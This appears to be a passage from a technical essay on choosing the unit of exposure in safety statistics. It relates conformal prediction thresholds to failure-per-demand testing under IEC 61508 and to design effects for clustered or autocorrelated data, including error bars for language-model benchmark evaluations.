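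Liang and colleagues' planner reintroduces selection in a different way, because it can choose the confidence level for each step after the forecasts are available. Their bound assumes that coverage at every step is at least the chosen level. Conformal prediction guarantees this for levels fixed in advance. If the planner chooses lower confidence levels mainly in crowded scenes, and forecasts are worse there, actual coverage can fall below the chosen level.

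Calibrating on trajectories the planner has selected would not make calibration match use, because the margin influences which trajectory the planner selects. After recalibration the planner would choose differently, and the new threshold would again be applied to trajectories that differ from those used to compute it.

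## Letting the hazard decide the unit

Calibrating on time steps, clusters or episodes starts with a search for items in the data that can be reordered. Safety engineers usually start from the harm, by defining what a failure is. They then choose what to count failures against, such as hours of operation or occasions on which a device has to act, before collecting data in that unit.

The right unit depends on the harm, even when the program and its failures are the same. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997) gives the example of a spacecraft program that runs in short cycles, called frames, and fails in bursts. If each failed frame loses one photograph, the loss is proportional to the number of failed frames, so the failure rate per frame is the right measure. If the first failure ends the mission, only the time until the first burst matters. If the spacecraft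 can coast through a short burst, the engineer needs to know how often bursts occur and how long they last.

A badly chosen unit of exposure can hide a failure. Suppose a car's emergency brake is needed once in 1,000 hours of driving, for two seconds, and fails. A camera taking 10 frames a second records 36 million frames over the 1,000 hours, and the brake fails in 20 of them. The error rate is 0.00006% per frame but 100% per emergency.

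### Failures per demand and failures per hour

IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets targets for safety functions, such as shutting down a reactor when its temperature rises too far. If a function seldom has to act, the standard limits its probability of failure on demand, meaning on each occasion when it has to act. If the function acts often or all the time, the standard limits its dangerous failures per hour. It divides these targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). At SIL 3, a function may fail on between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 demands, or have between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures an hour.

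The two measures are linked by how often demands occur:

$$\text{failures per hour}=\text{demands per hour}\times P(\text{failure on demand}).$$

If an emergency brake fails once in every 1,000 uses and is needed once every 1,000 hours, it fails once every million hours. In a city with ten times as many emergencies, the same brake fails ten times as often per hour. The hourly failure rate therefore depends on an assumption about how often emergencies occur.

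The standard sets these numbers for the complete safety function, including its hardware, but none for the software alone. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, argue that the software must inherit a reliability requirement from the function it serves. They know of very few projects that have shown an assessor that their software meets that requirement.

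### One demand is a whole sequence of inputs

A protection system rarely reacts to a single reading. It follows temperatures, pressures and flows as they change, and it can fail at any point during that sequence. Littlewood and Strigini therefore advise testers to check whether successive inputs are correlated. If they are, each test case has to be a whole trajectory of inputs, covering a full manoeuvre or mission.

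Tal, McCollin and Bendell make the same choice in *Reliability Demonstration for Safety-Critical Systems*, which models testing as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are inputs that the software handles correctly, and black balls are inputs on which it fails. In their version, each ball is a complete mission or demand, and the tester draws its input values, their order, their timing and its length at random. A failure at any moment makes the ball black, and the tester moves on to the next one. This reduces a long run of dependent moments to a single result, as the worst-step score does for errors.

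In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) built such demands for a control system at a test reactor in Idaho. They took accident sequences from the plant's risk assessment, simulated the pressure, temperature and flow during each one, and fed the simulated signals to the control system to see when it would order a shutdown. Each simulated accident counts as one test, although it contains many readings.

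The demands must also be independent of one another. Protection software usually meets this condition because it returns to the same initial state after each demand. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) explains that software with a memory can qualify too. A program that reacts when a temperature rises too fast has to remember earlier readings, so its response to one reading depends on those before it. But if the program is reset from time to time, its response to the whole sequence of readings since the last reset depends only on that sequence.

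### How many failure-free demands a claim needs

Suppose the software fails on each demand with probability $\theta$, and the demands are independent. It then gets through $n$ demands without a failure with probability $(1-\theta)^n$. A tester who accepts at most a 5% risk of passing software this bad needs

$$(1-\theta)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\theta)}\approx\frac{3.0}{\theta}.$$

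The approximation uses $\ln(1-\theta)\approx-\theta$ for small $\theta$. For a 1% risk, the constant rises from 3.0 to $\ln 100\approx4.6$. Supporting a claim of at most $10^{-x}$ failures per demand takes about $3\times10^x$ failure-free demands at 95% confidence and $4.6\times10^x$ at 99%. For one failure in 1,000 demands, Tal and colleagues give the exact counts as 2,995 and 4,603.

Testers at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England used this kind of argument. They ran the final version of the computer-based protection system through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that its probability of failure on demand was at most $10^{-3}$, at 99% confidence (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020, *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*). With no failures, 5,000 demands give an upper limit of $\ln(100)/5{,}000$, or $0.92\times10^{-3}$, just inside the claim.

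Ladkin describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its limit. Strictly, the 95% describes the test, which software exactly at the limit would pass 5% of the time. The chance that software that passes meets its limit also depends on how good such software usually is.

| Level | Permitted failures per demand | Failure-free demands for the upper end, 95% | For the lower end, 95% | Permitted failures per hour | Failure-free hours for the upper end, 95% |
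|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | 30 | 300 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | 300 | 3,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 30,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | 300,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 300 million |

Published tables can differ by a factor of ten. Ladkin's counts are high enough to bring the software under the upper end of each band, while an annex to IEC 61508, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), gives counts high enough to reach the lower end. Even the more lenient count, 300 million hours, is about 34,000 years of operation for a single copy.

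A failure during testing need not rule out the claim. At 95% confidence, one failure in 4,742 demands or two in 6,294 also supports a limit of one in 1,000. But Tal and colleagues let the tester accept the software at the first point where it qualifies, whether with zero, one or two failures, and this gives bad software several chances to pass. By the binomial formula, software with a failure probability of exactly one in 1,000 per demand would qualify at one of the three points about 9% of the time, not 5%. In their simulation, it passed in 11 of 100 runs. After a repair, the count restarts from zero because the corrected program is a different product.

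Failure-free testing is closely related to split conformal prediction. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the largest of $n$ independent calibration scores. The realised miss rate exceeds $\theta$ only if all $n$ scores fell below the level that a share $\theta$ of the population exceeds. This has probability $(1-\theta)^n$, the same formula as for failure-free testing. With 200 trips, this threshold gives an average miss rate of 0.5% and, with 95% confidence, a miss rate of at most 1.5%, which is the figure safety engineers usually ask for.

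### Objections to counting failure-free runs

Daniels and Tudor reject the whole approach for most software. A program, unlike a worn bearing, does the same thing every time in the same circumstances, so they see no basis for giving it a failure rate. In one of their examples, a program adds one to a counter each time it runs, and after 65,535 runs the counter wraps to zero and causes a failure. By the rule above, 65,535 clean runs would support a limit of 0.005% per run, but the next run would certainly fail. In another, a program mishandles 29 February. It could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail the next day.

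Ladkin and Littlewood's side of the argument places the randomness in the inputs, because nobody knows when the software will meet a case it handles wrongly. Littlewood and Strigini count the program's stored values among the inputs. For the counter, this means either resetting it before each run, if that also happens in real use, or starting each test from a value drawn as it would occur in use. The 65,536th run is not exchangeable with the earlier ones, so the formula was never valid for that sequence. This answers the example, but it doesn't help a tester who doesn't know the counter exists. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, while DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, warns against assigning failure rates to software based on how it was developed.

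Hours are harder to use as units than demands because an hour has no natural starting state. Daniels and Tudor note that a million copies running for an hour each give the same total as one copy running for a million hours, yet show nothing about a copy's second hour. Ladkin considers a client who has logged 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. He doubts the hourly rule's assumption that failure is equally likely at every moment, because a system that has just started is in a different state from one in which an error is already building up. He takes the whole run from start-up to shutdown as the unit. If runs average 1,000 hours, the client has 100,000 of them, which supports a claim that at most 0.003% of runs fail. On average, this is the same as the hourly claim, but it applies only to a new use whose runs last about as long as the logged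 ones.

Ladkin thinks even this claim is close to infeasible because exactly the logged input sequences would have to recur in the new use. The mathematics requires only that the new sequences come from the same distribution as the old ones, which is still hard to show. He gives the example of software with a maintenance mode that never occurs in the operating logs. If the new application occasionally sends the combination of inputs that switches the mode on, the software will fail there despite its clean record.

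The test must also recognise every failure. This is fairly easy in a nuclear test, where each simulated emergency ought to end in a shutdown, but harder when judging whether a chatbot gave harmful advice. If the judge catches a random 80% of failures, the number of demands needed for a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands rises by a quarter, from 3,000 to 3,750.

### Crashes per million miles

Exposure in driving is usually measured by distance. A car is at risk for the whole trip, not only in emergencies, and a long trip offers more chances to crash than a short one. A rate per trip would fall if passengers merely split their journeys into shorter ones.

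Suppose an operator of driverless cars records 8 crashes in 10 million miles, a rate of 0.8 per million. The count of independent rare events follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% interval for the true rate therefore runs from 0.35 crashes per million miles, where 8 or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance, to 1.58, where 8 or fewer would. If human drivers on the same roads crash twice per million miles, the data favour the driverless cars.

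The miles of one trip depend on one another as much as its frames do, but the interval doesn't treat miles as separate tests. It depends on the number of crashes and is valid as long as the crashes are independent. But crashes can cluster too. Suppose the 8 crashes were 4 pairs, each with two cars hitting the same badly marked barrier on the same day. The operator then has 4 independent events, and the interval for the crash rate widens to 0.22–2.05 per million miles, which now includes the human rate.

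Testing for rare harms takes a great many miles, even with a perfect record. If the benchmark is one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. Counting bad frames instead gives far more data, but practically all bad frames are harmless, so reducing their number need not reduce crashes. A car averaging 25 miles an hour at 10 frames a second records 1.44 billion frames in a million miles. At a frame error rate of 0.1%, that makes 1.44 million bad frames for every 0.8 crashes.

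### From frames to trips

A trip is a much smaller step up from a frame than a crash is, but a frame rate still gives only a range for the share of bad trips, just as a miss rate per step did for episodes. Suppose an operator knows that 0.1% of frames have an unacceptable error and that every trip has 50 frames. Between 0.1% and 5% of trips are then bad, and if the frames are independent, the figure is $1-0.999^{50}$, or 4.9%. Where the true figure lies depends on $c$, the average number of bad frames in trips that have at least one:

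$$P(\text{bad trip})=\frac{50\times 0.1\%}{c}=\frac{5\%}{c}.$$

The missing number $c$ is often available in the logs. Among the fleet's 10,000 frames, a 0.1% error rate means 10 bad frames. They may lie in ten different trips, giving an estimate of 5% bad trips, or all in one trip, giving 0.5%. An engineer who pools the frames and drops the trip labels can no longer tell these cases apart. (One bad trip in 200 is not much evidence, either. The 95% upper limit is 2.35%.)

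Now suppose that the operator finds no bad frames among the 10,000. If the frames are independent, the 95% upper limit is $3/10{,}000$, or 0.03% per frame. But if an error affects every frame of its trip, the operator has in effect run only 200 tests, and the limit is $3/200$, or 1.5% per frame, which is 50 times higher.

The gap disappears when the claim is about trips. If frames are independent and the limit for each is 0.03%, the limit for a 50-frame trip is $1-0.9997^{50}$, or 1.5%. If errors fill the trip, the limit is also 1.5%. The calculation needs only the 200 clean trips the operator has observed, provided trips are independent. An operator whose hazard is counted per trip therefore doesn't need to measure the dependence between frames, as long as frames in new trips are sampled in the same way.

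Littlewood and Strigini describe what happens when an analyst wrongly assumes independence. Correlation between test runs makes the estimated failure rate per run too optimistic, as with the 0.03% above. If the rate per run is correct, correlation in operation makes the analyst predict too many failed missions, as with the prediction of 4.9% bad trips when the true figure may be 0.1%. If runs are correlated in both, the prediction can be too high or too low. Their remedy is to choose a longer run that is independent of the next in both the test and operation.

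### When harm takes several misses in a row

So far, one bad frame has counted as a failure of the whole trip. But Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues note in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software* that a controlled system can usually withstand a short burst of software errors, so engineers have to define system failure over successive cycles. Similarly, a car can usually tolerate losing sight of a cyclist for a tenth of a second, because the planner can rely on the previous frame.

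Suppose that harm requires five misses in a row and that the frame miss rate is 1%. If misses are independent, the chance that five given consecutive frames all miss is $0.01^5$, or $10^{-10}$. Suppose instead that each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9. The chance is then

$$0.01\times0.9^4=0.66\%,$$

about 66 million times as high, with the same miss rate per frame.

Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation*, describe software runs with a model of this kind, in which the outcome of each run depends only on the one before. If $m$ is the long-run miss rate and $r$ the chance of a miss after a miss, a miss follows a hit with probability

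$$a=\frac{m(1-r)}{1-m}.$$

With $m=1\%$ and $r=0.9$, this is about 0.1%. Misses start rarely but last ten frames on average. For trips of 50 frames, the model gives the following.

| | Misses independent | A miss follows a miss with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with at least one miss | 39.5% | 5.8% |
| Trips with five misses in a row | about 5 in a billion | 3.6% |

Assuming that misses are independent across frames is much too pessimistic if a single miss causes harm and far too optimistic if harm takes five misses. The direction of the error depends on how harm is defined, and a more accurate frame miss rate wouldn't change it.

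Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi conclude that assuming independence is optimistic even for single failures. This looks like the opposite of what Littlewood and Strigini found for missions because the two comparisons hold different quantities fixed. Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi fix the chance of a failure after a success and raise the chance of a failure after a failure, so clustering adds failures. With a 0.1% chance of a miss after a hit, misses occur about every 990 frames if they are independent and every 100 frames if $r=0.9$. Littlewood and Strigini fix the overall failure rate, so clustering only rearranges the failures. Their comparison is the relevant one for an operator who measured the miss rate on all frames, since that operator knows the overall rate.

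*Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis* (Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico, 1994) already included the idea that repeated small failures can add up to one large one. The paper studies programs that repeat the same computation many times during a mission and gives a physical reason why their failures cluster. The inputs on which a program fails tend to lie next to each other, in "contiguous failure regions", and successive inputs often follow a continuous path. Once the path enters a failure region, it stays there for several steps. For example, a camera model may misjudge distances whenever the low sun is within a few degrees of the direction of travel. Because the car turns gradually, the error persists for many frames and ends when the road bends.

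Their model allows for this dependence and for missions that fail because several non-fatal failures occur together. They used it to study both the probability of completing a fixed-length mission and a combined measure of reliability and performance. The five-miss example includes both features of the model, with the 0.9 representing the slow path through a failure region and the five misses in a row representing the mission's tolerance.

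*Dependability of iterative software* (Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico, 1995), by the same researchers, builds such a model from inputs that are easier to get from tests than the probability of every transition. Each cycle can end in success, a benign failure or a catastrophic one, and the user supplies the long-run share of each outcome and the correlation between cycles. In the two-state model above, the miss rate $m$ and the correlation $\rho$ between neighbouring frames give $r=m+(1-m)\rho$. For example, a miss rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.899 give $r=0.9$.

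How long a tolerance of five frames lasts depends on the camera's frame rate. It is half a second at 10 frames a second but only a quarter of a second at 20, although the car and the cyclist move at the same speeds. At the higher rate, a failure region that takes one second to cross also produces twice as many misses in a row. If a hazard grows with the time spent blind, its limit should therefore be set in seconds and then converted to frames.

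### Putting a conformal margin into a safety argument

A statement such as "the margin covers 99.9% of frames" can't support a safety argument on its own. The engineer has to name the unit that was calibrated, the exposure against which harm is counted, and the conversion from one to the other. For the emergency brake, the chain might be

$$\text{collisions per hour}\le d\times p_{\text{miss}}\times p_{\text{harm}}+h_0,$$

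where $d$ is the number of emergencies per hour, $p_{\text{miss}}$ the chance that the error exceeds the margin at some point during an emergency, and $p_{\text{harm}}$ the chance that such a miss leads to a collision. The last term, $h_0$, is the rate of collisions that happen although the margin held, for instance because the brakes were worn.

If an emergency occurs once in 1,000 hours and the system misses one emergency in 1,000, missed emergencies cause at most $10^{-6}$ collisions per hour, even if every miss ends in a collision. An engineer who claims a lower rate because some misses are harmless needs separate evidence that $p_{\text{harm}}$, the probability that a miss ends in a collision, is below 1. Conformal prediction can bound only $p_{\text{miss}}$, the probability of missing an emergency, and only if the calibration unit is an emergency. Scoring each recorded emergency by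 its worst frame makes the emergency the unit. A miss level of one in 1,000 then needs at least 999 recorded emergencies for a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets, or 2,995 for a limit that holds with 95% confidence.

Calibrating on frames and converting the result to trips saves no data, although frames are far easier to collect than emergencies. By the union bound, a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ per frame gives at most $5\times10^{-4}$ per trip of 50 frames. Demonstrating the frame rate takes 300,000 independent frames without a failure, which is 6,000 trips. Testing trips directly for a limit of $5\times10^{-4}$ also takes 6,000 failure-free trips. If the frames within a trip depend on one another, 300,000 frames may be far too few to demonstrate the frame rate, but 6,000 failure-free trips still demonstrate the trip limit.

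Per-frame claims about components are still useful, for instance in design. Littlewood and Strigini describe how a designer divides a budget of acceptable failures for the whole system among its components, using a reliability model to show that the system will stay within the budget if each component stays within its share. A perception team needs a figure for its own component that it can check after every software update, long before anyone has driven 6,000 trips.

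Frames can also help estimate the rate of rare harms. Suppose the frame miss rate is 0.1%, half of all misses are followed by another miss, and harm takes five misses in a row. In 2,000 trips of 50 frames each, the engineer would expect about 50 bursts of misses, but only about 3 lasting five frames or more. The engineer can estimate how long bursts last more reliably from all 50 than from the 3 long ones, then use the two-state model to predict the rate of long bursts. This is valid if the chance of another miss does not depend on how long the burst has already lasted. A lens covered in mud would violate this condition, because the misses would last until someone cleaned it.

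Bishop and Povyakalo work out a conversion from component tests to a system claim that needs no assumption about how the components fail together. They did this because testers of the protection systems at Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C could get only one component at a time. Suppose a system has three different components and fails when at least two of them fail on the same demand. Each component has passed 2,500 independent tests. In the worst case, two of them share a fault that a fraction $q$ of demands triggers. The chance that both pass all their tests despite this fault is $(1-q)^{2{,}500}\times(1-q)^{2{,}500}=(1-q)^{5{,}000}$. At 99% confidence, the upper limit on the system's probability of failure per demand is therefore $\ln(100)/5{,}000$, the same as after 5,000 failure-free tests of the complete system.

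In general, they look for the smallest total number of tests on any set of components whose joint failure brings down the system. If that total is $N_{\min}$, the limit at confidence $1-\alpha$ is

$$q\le\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N_{\min}}.$$

The test counts can be added because every component test is a demand in the same sense as a demand on the whole system, and because the tests are independent. Tests of a car's camera, radar and laser scanner would often not be independent. If engineers evaluate all three sensors on the same 2,500 recorded emergencies, a shared fault has only 2,500 chances to appear, and the system's limit is twice as high.

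## How much information dependent observations carry

The fleet operator's 10,000 frames come from only 200 trips, and people who prefer different units disagree about how much information the extra frames add. At a 10% miss level, pooling the frames barely lowers average coverage, but dependence makes realised coverage vary more from one calibration set to the next. This extra variation grows with the similarity of frames within a trip, and a standard formula from survey statistics uses that similarity to calculate the equivalent number of independent frames.

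### The design effect

The formula comes from Leslie Kish, a survey statistician who set it out in a 1965 textbook. Take $b$ independent clusters of $m$ observations each, $n=bm$ in all. Every observation has variance $\sigma^2$, and two observations from the same cluster have correlation $\rho$. The variance of one cluster's total consists of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

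Adding up the $b$ clusters and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the overall mean,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The first factor is the variance for independent observations. The bracket is the design effect, and $n$ divided by it is the effective sample size, which is $n$ when $\rho=0$ and $b$, the number of clusters, when $\rho=1$.

When the correlation $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, extra observations from the same clusters soon add little information. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $b/\rho$ but never exceeds it. With 200 trips and a correlation of 0.2, the limit is 1,000 frames. Fifty frames per trip give an effective sample size of 926, and 500 frames per trip give 992.

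Economists call the same expression the Moulton factor. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that in large clusters even a tiny correlation can lead to large errors. With 36,000 frames per trip and a correlation of 0.001, the design effect is 37, and a margin of error computed from the frame count is about six times too small.

### The design effect for a threshold

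Kish's formula is about a mean, but the operator is estimating a threshold. Noonan, an independent researcher, proves in a preprint that the same kind of factor applies to realised coverage, with a different correlation in it. (He checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step.)

The operator's threshold is the 9,001st smallest frame score, so realised coverage is below 89% exactly when at least 9,001 calibration frames score below the population's 89th percentile. On average 8,900 do, so the probability of coverage below 89% is the probability that the count exceeds its mean by at least 101. The count is a sum of yes-or-no indicators, one per frame, and Kish's formula gives its variance.

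For a target coverage $p$, the result for a large number of trips is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{realised coverage})\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho_I(p)],\qquad \rho_I(p)=\frac{\delta(p)-p^2}{p(1-p)},$$

where $\delta(p)$ is the probability that two frames of the same trip both fall below the population's $p$-quantile. The indicator correlation $\rho_I(p)$ measures whether frames of one trip tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. The trips have to be independent, and the test frame has to come from a new one. Noonan does not claim to have invented the use of indicators, which statisticians applied to quantiles from surveys as early as 1952. He adds the direct link to realised coverage.

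For the fleet operator, an indicator correlation of 0.2 gives a design effect of $1+49\times0.2=10.8$.

| Frames within a trip | Design effect | Effective frames | Standard deviation of realised coverage | Chance of realised coverage under 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 10,000 | 0.3 points | 0.06% |
| Indicator correlation 0.2 | 10.8 | 926 | 1.0 points | 16% |
| Identical | 50 | 200 | 2.1 points | 29% |

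The formula uses the average correlation over all pairs of frames in a trip, so the pairs need not be equally correlated. The average could be 0.2, for example, if neighbouring sampled frames have a correlation of 0.85 and each further step multiplies the correlation by 0.85. The average of 0.2 is an assumption here, but correlations of this size do occur in AI data. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.27 between the scores of language-model answers to the same prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.266 for one outcome, so its 2,400 answers carry as much information as 396 independent answers.

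The last row of the table has an exact law, which Ramos and colleagues derive. Identical frames sort into blocks of $m$ equal values, so the $k$-th smallest frame score is the $\lceil k/m\rceil$-th smallest trip score. Trips are independent, so

$$\text{realised coverage}\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(\lceil k/m\rceil,\;b+1-\lceil k/m\rceil\big).$$

For the operator, $9{,}001/50$ rounds up to 181, which gives the Beta(181, 20) already mentioned. Hierarchical conformal prediction uses rank 9,045 on these data, which falls in the same block and so gives the same threshold.

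### Why the correlation of the scores misleads

The correlation between frames' errors, which an engineer might use to measure how alike the frames are, can be a very poor guide to the threshold. Noonan constructs a case in which the correlation is zero although the frames clearly depend on each other.

Take trips with two frames, and express each error as a percentile between 0 and 1. On half of the trips the second error equals the first, $U$. On the other half it is the mirror image, $1-U$. The positive and negative relations cancel, so the correlation of the errors is exactly 0. Now look at the worst 10% of errors. If the first frame is among them, the second is too on half of the trips, against one in ten if the frames were independent. The probability that both are among the worst 10% is 0.05, and

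$$\rho_I(0.9)=\frac{0.05-0.01}{0.09}=\frac49.$$

The design effect is 13/9, so the variance of realised coverage is 44% higher than the value calculated from the error correlation. If the second error equals the first on only 30% of trips, their correlation is −0.4. The formula then gives a design effect of 0.6, which would mean that clustering made the estimate more precise, but the true design effect is 1.22.

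Using the correlation between errors instead of the correlation between indicators can also understate how much information the data carry. In the weather example, the errors of two frames from one trip have a correlation of 0.375. At the 2.4-metre threshold, which only rainy trips exceed, the indicator correlation is only 0.11. The 10,000 frames are therefore worth about 1,550 independent frames, but using the error correlation would give about 520.

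*Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) warns that the usual adjustment factor for clustering may not apply to skewed or ranked outcomes, because that factor is for the mean and other statistics have different ones.

### What simulations and data show

Noonan simulated 50 clusters of four observations with normally distributed scores, set a threshold for 90% coverage, and repeated this 20,000 times for each correlation.

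| Correlation of scores | Indicator correlation | Simulated standard deviation | Predicted from indicators | Predicted from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.12 points | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 2.34 | 2.36 | 2.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 3.88 | 3.82 | 4.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.14 | 4.23 | 4.23 |

The prediction from indicators stays within about 2%. A second simulation used three quite different kinds of dependence, each tuned to have an indicator correlation of 0.5 at the threshold. The formula predicts 3.35 points for all three, and the simulated values were 3.31, 3.38 and 3.34.

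The two correlations also differ in real data. Noonan scored each SQuAD 2.0 question by how strongly a language model preferred "no answer" to its best answer. The within-paragraph correlation of these scores was −0.003. When he replaced each score with whether it lay below the 90th percentile, the correlation was 0.064, far above what shuffling the paragraph labels produces.

Noonan's most useful experiment uses 14,041 sentences from 946 documents and a score that another researcher had defined for a model that finds names in text. He treated the whole collection as the population. He drew about 1,000 sentences at a time, either singly or as whole documents, then computed a threshold from each draw and recorded its coverage. He repeated this 4,000 times for each design. Sentences drawn singly behaved like about 1,000 independent observations, as expected. The results for whole documents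 follow.

| Target coverage | Indicator correlation | Effective size, predicted | Effective size, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.135 | 217 | 217 |
| 80% | 0.083 | 311 | 326 |
| 90% | 0.037 | 497 | 485 |
| 95% | 0.027 | 575 | 621 |

The same 1,000 rows carry as much information as 217 independent observations for a threshold at the median and 621 for one at the 95th percentile, so a data set has no single effective sample size.

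Clustering can matter more at extreme thresholds. Indicator correlation falls towards the tail in the normal simulations and the weather example, but it rises if extreme errors have a cause that affects the whole trip. Suppose one trip in 100 has mud on the lens, every error on a muddy trip is larger than any error on a clean trip, and frames are otherwise independent. The indicator correlation is then 0.09 at the 90th percentile and 1 at the 99th. At the 99th percentile, 10,000 frames from 200 trips carry exactly as much information as 200 independent frames.

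### Trips of different lengths

When clusters differ in size, the average size is the wrong $m$. A trip with 80 frames contains 3,160 pairs of frames and one with 20 frames only 190, so long trips contribute most of the dependence. The right figure weights each trip by its length:

$$\tilde m=\frac{\sum_j m_j^2}{\sum_j m_j}.$$

If half of the operator's trips have 20 frames and half have 80, the average is still 50, but $\tilde m$ is 68. With an indicator correlation of 0.2, the design effect rises from 10.8 to 14.4, and the effective sample size falls from 926 to 694. In one of Noonan's simulations, with cluster sizes from 1 to 16, using the plain average cluster size understated the standard deviation of realised coverage by 29%.

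This correction assumes that a trip's length has nothing to do with its errors. Noonan tested a data set with 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, in which questions with more rows tended to have lower scores. The formula predicted that clustering would multiply the standard deviation by 5.55. Resampling whole questions gave 4.46, or about 1,300 effective rows instead of the predicted 812. (He had to add small random amounts to the published scores, which take only nine values, so the figures don't describe the system that produced them.)

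### One long record

A single record has no clusters, but the same reasoning applies to pairs of frames at each distance in time. If $r_j$ is the correlation between the indicators of frames $j$ steps apart, the variance that Ramos and colleagues take from earlier work on quantiles amounts to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{realised coverage})\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+2(r_1+r_2+r_3+\cdots)\big].$$

This holds when the test frame is far enough from the calibration frames to be nearly independent of them. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor $r$ at every step, the terms in round brackets add up to $r/(1-r)$, and

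$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}.$$

With a lag-one correlation of 0.95, the hour-long drive of 36,000 frames has about 920 effective frames, or one every four seconds. Recording at 20 frames a second instead of 10 doubles the number of frames, but the correlation between neighbouring frames rises to 0.975 and the effective number stays at about 920. The effective number is very sensitive to the correlation when it is near 1. For the original 36,000 frames, it falls to about 180 at a correlation of 0.99 and to 18 at 0.999.

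In another preprint, *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, the independent researcher Schessl (2026) applied this formula to 11,639 pairs of turns from 202 chatbot conversations. He credits the formula to a 1983 paper by the oceanographer Dudley Chelton. Running totals, such as cumulative sentiment, had an average lag-one correlation of 0.928, so the 11,639 pairs carry as much information as 435 independent ones. A measure of how much the meaning changed from one turn to the next had a correlation of 0.057, which makes the pairs equivalent to 10,394 independent ones. When he pooled all turns, 81 links between such measures and signs of manipulation looked significant. After he corrected for dependence, 34 of them (42%) were no longer significant.

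The 42% deserves some caution because Schessl also reports rates of 14% for measures without memory and 33% for the rest. No mixture of those two rates can give 42%, so the totals must cover different sets of links. His held-out conversations are better evidence. In them, 57% of the measures that had survived the correction replicated, compared with 30% of those that had passed only the pooled test.

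The formula can also overstate the effective sample size when the data come from several trips or conversations. Schessl computes the correlation within each conversation and averages the results, which removes anything that all turns of a conversation share. In the weather example, frames are independent once the weather is known, so the lag-one correlation within each trip is 0 and the formula returns all 10,000 frames instead of the correct number, about 1,550. Schessl therefore also resamples whole conversations, which captures differences between conversations.

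### Clustered standard errors in language-model evaluations

People who test language models ran into the same issue with benchmark questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended clustered standard errors, a tool that economists already used routinely. For question scores $s_{i,c}$ in cluster $c$, with overall mean $\bar s$,

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2=SE_{\text{naive}}^2+\frac1{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s).$$

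The extra term adds up how much pairs from the same cluster vary together, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that every pair has the same correlation. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, which is about 9.3 for DROP, so its 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

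*evalci* (2026) describes a software library for these calculations and states that researchers still mostly report scores without error bars. Schessl found that 26 of about 30 papers with turn-level statistics did not correct for dependence. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to comparing any number of models.

Clustering can make a comparison between two models more precise when both run on the same data. If two perception models run on the same 200 trips, rain makes the task harder for both, and much of its effect cancels when the engineer subtracts one model's errors from the other's. *Who Gets Named* reports that, because its four language models all answered the same prompts, dividing the sample size by the usual design effect would have corrected in the wrong direction.

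Miller's method relies on a normal approximation, which needs many clusters. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated clustered benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. The naive and clustered intervals both contained the true accuracy less often than they should have, while intervals from a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each cluster contained it as often as they should have. That simulation favoured the Bayesian model because it drew its data from the distributions that the model assumed in advance. In further tests with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those from the normal approximation.

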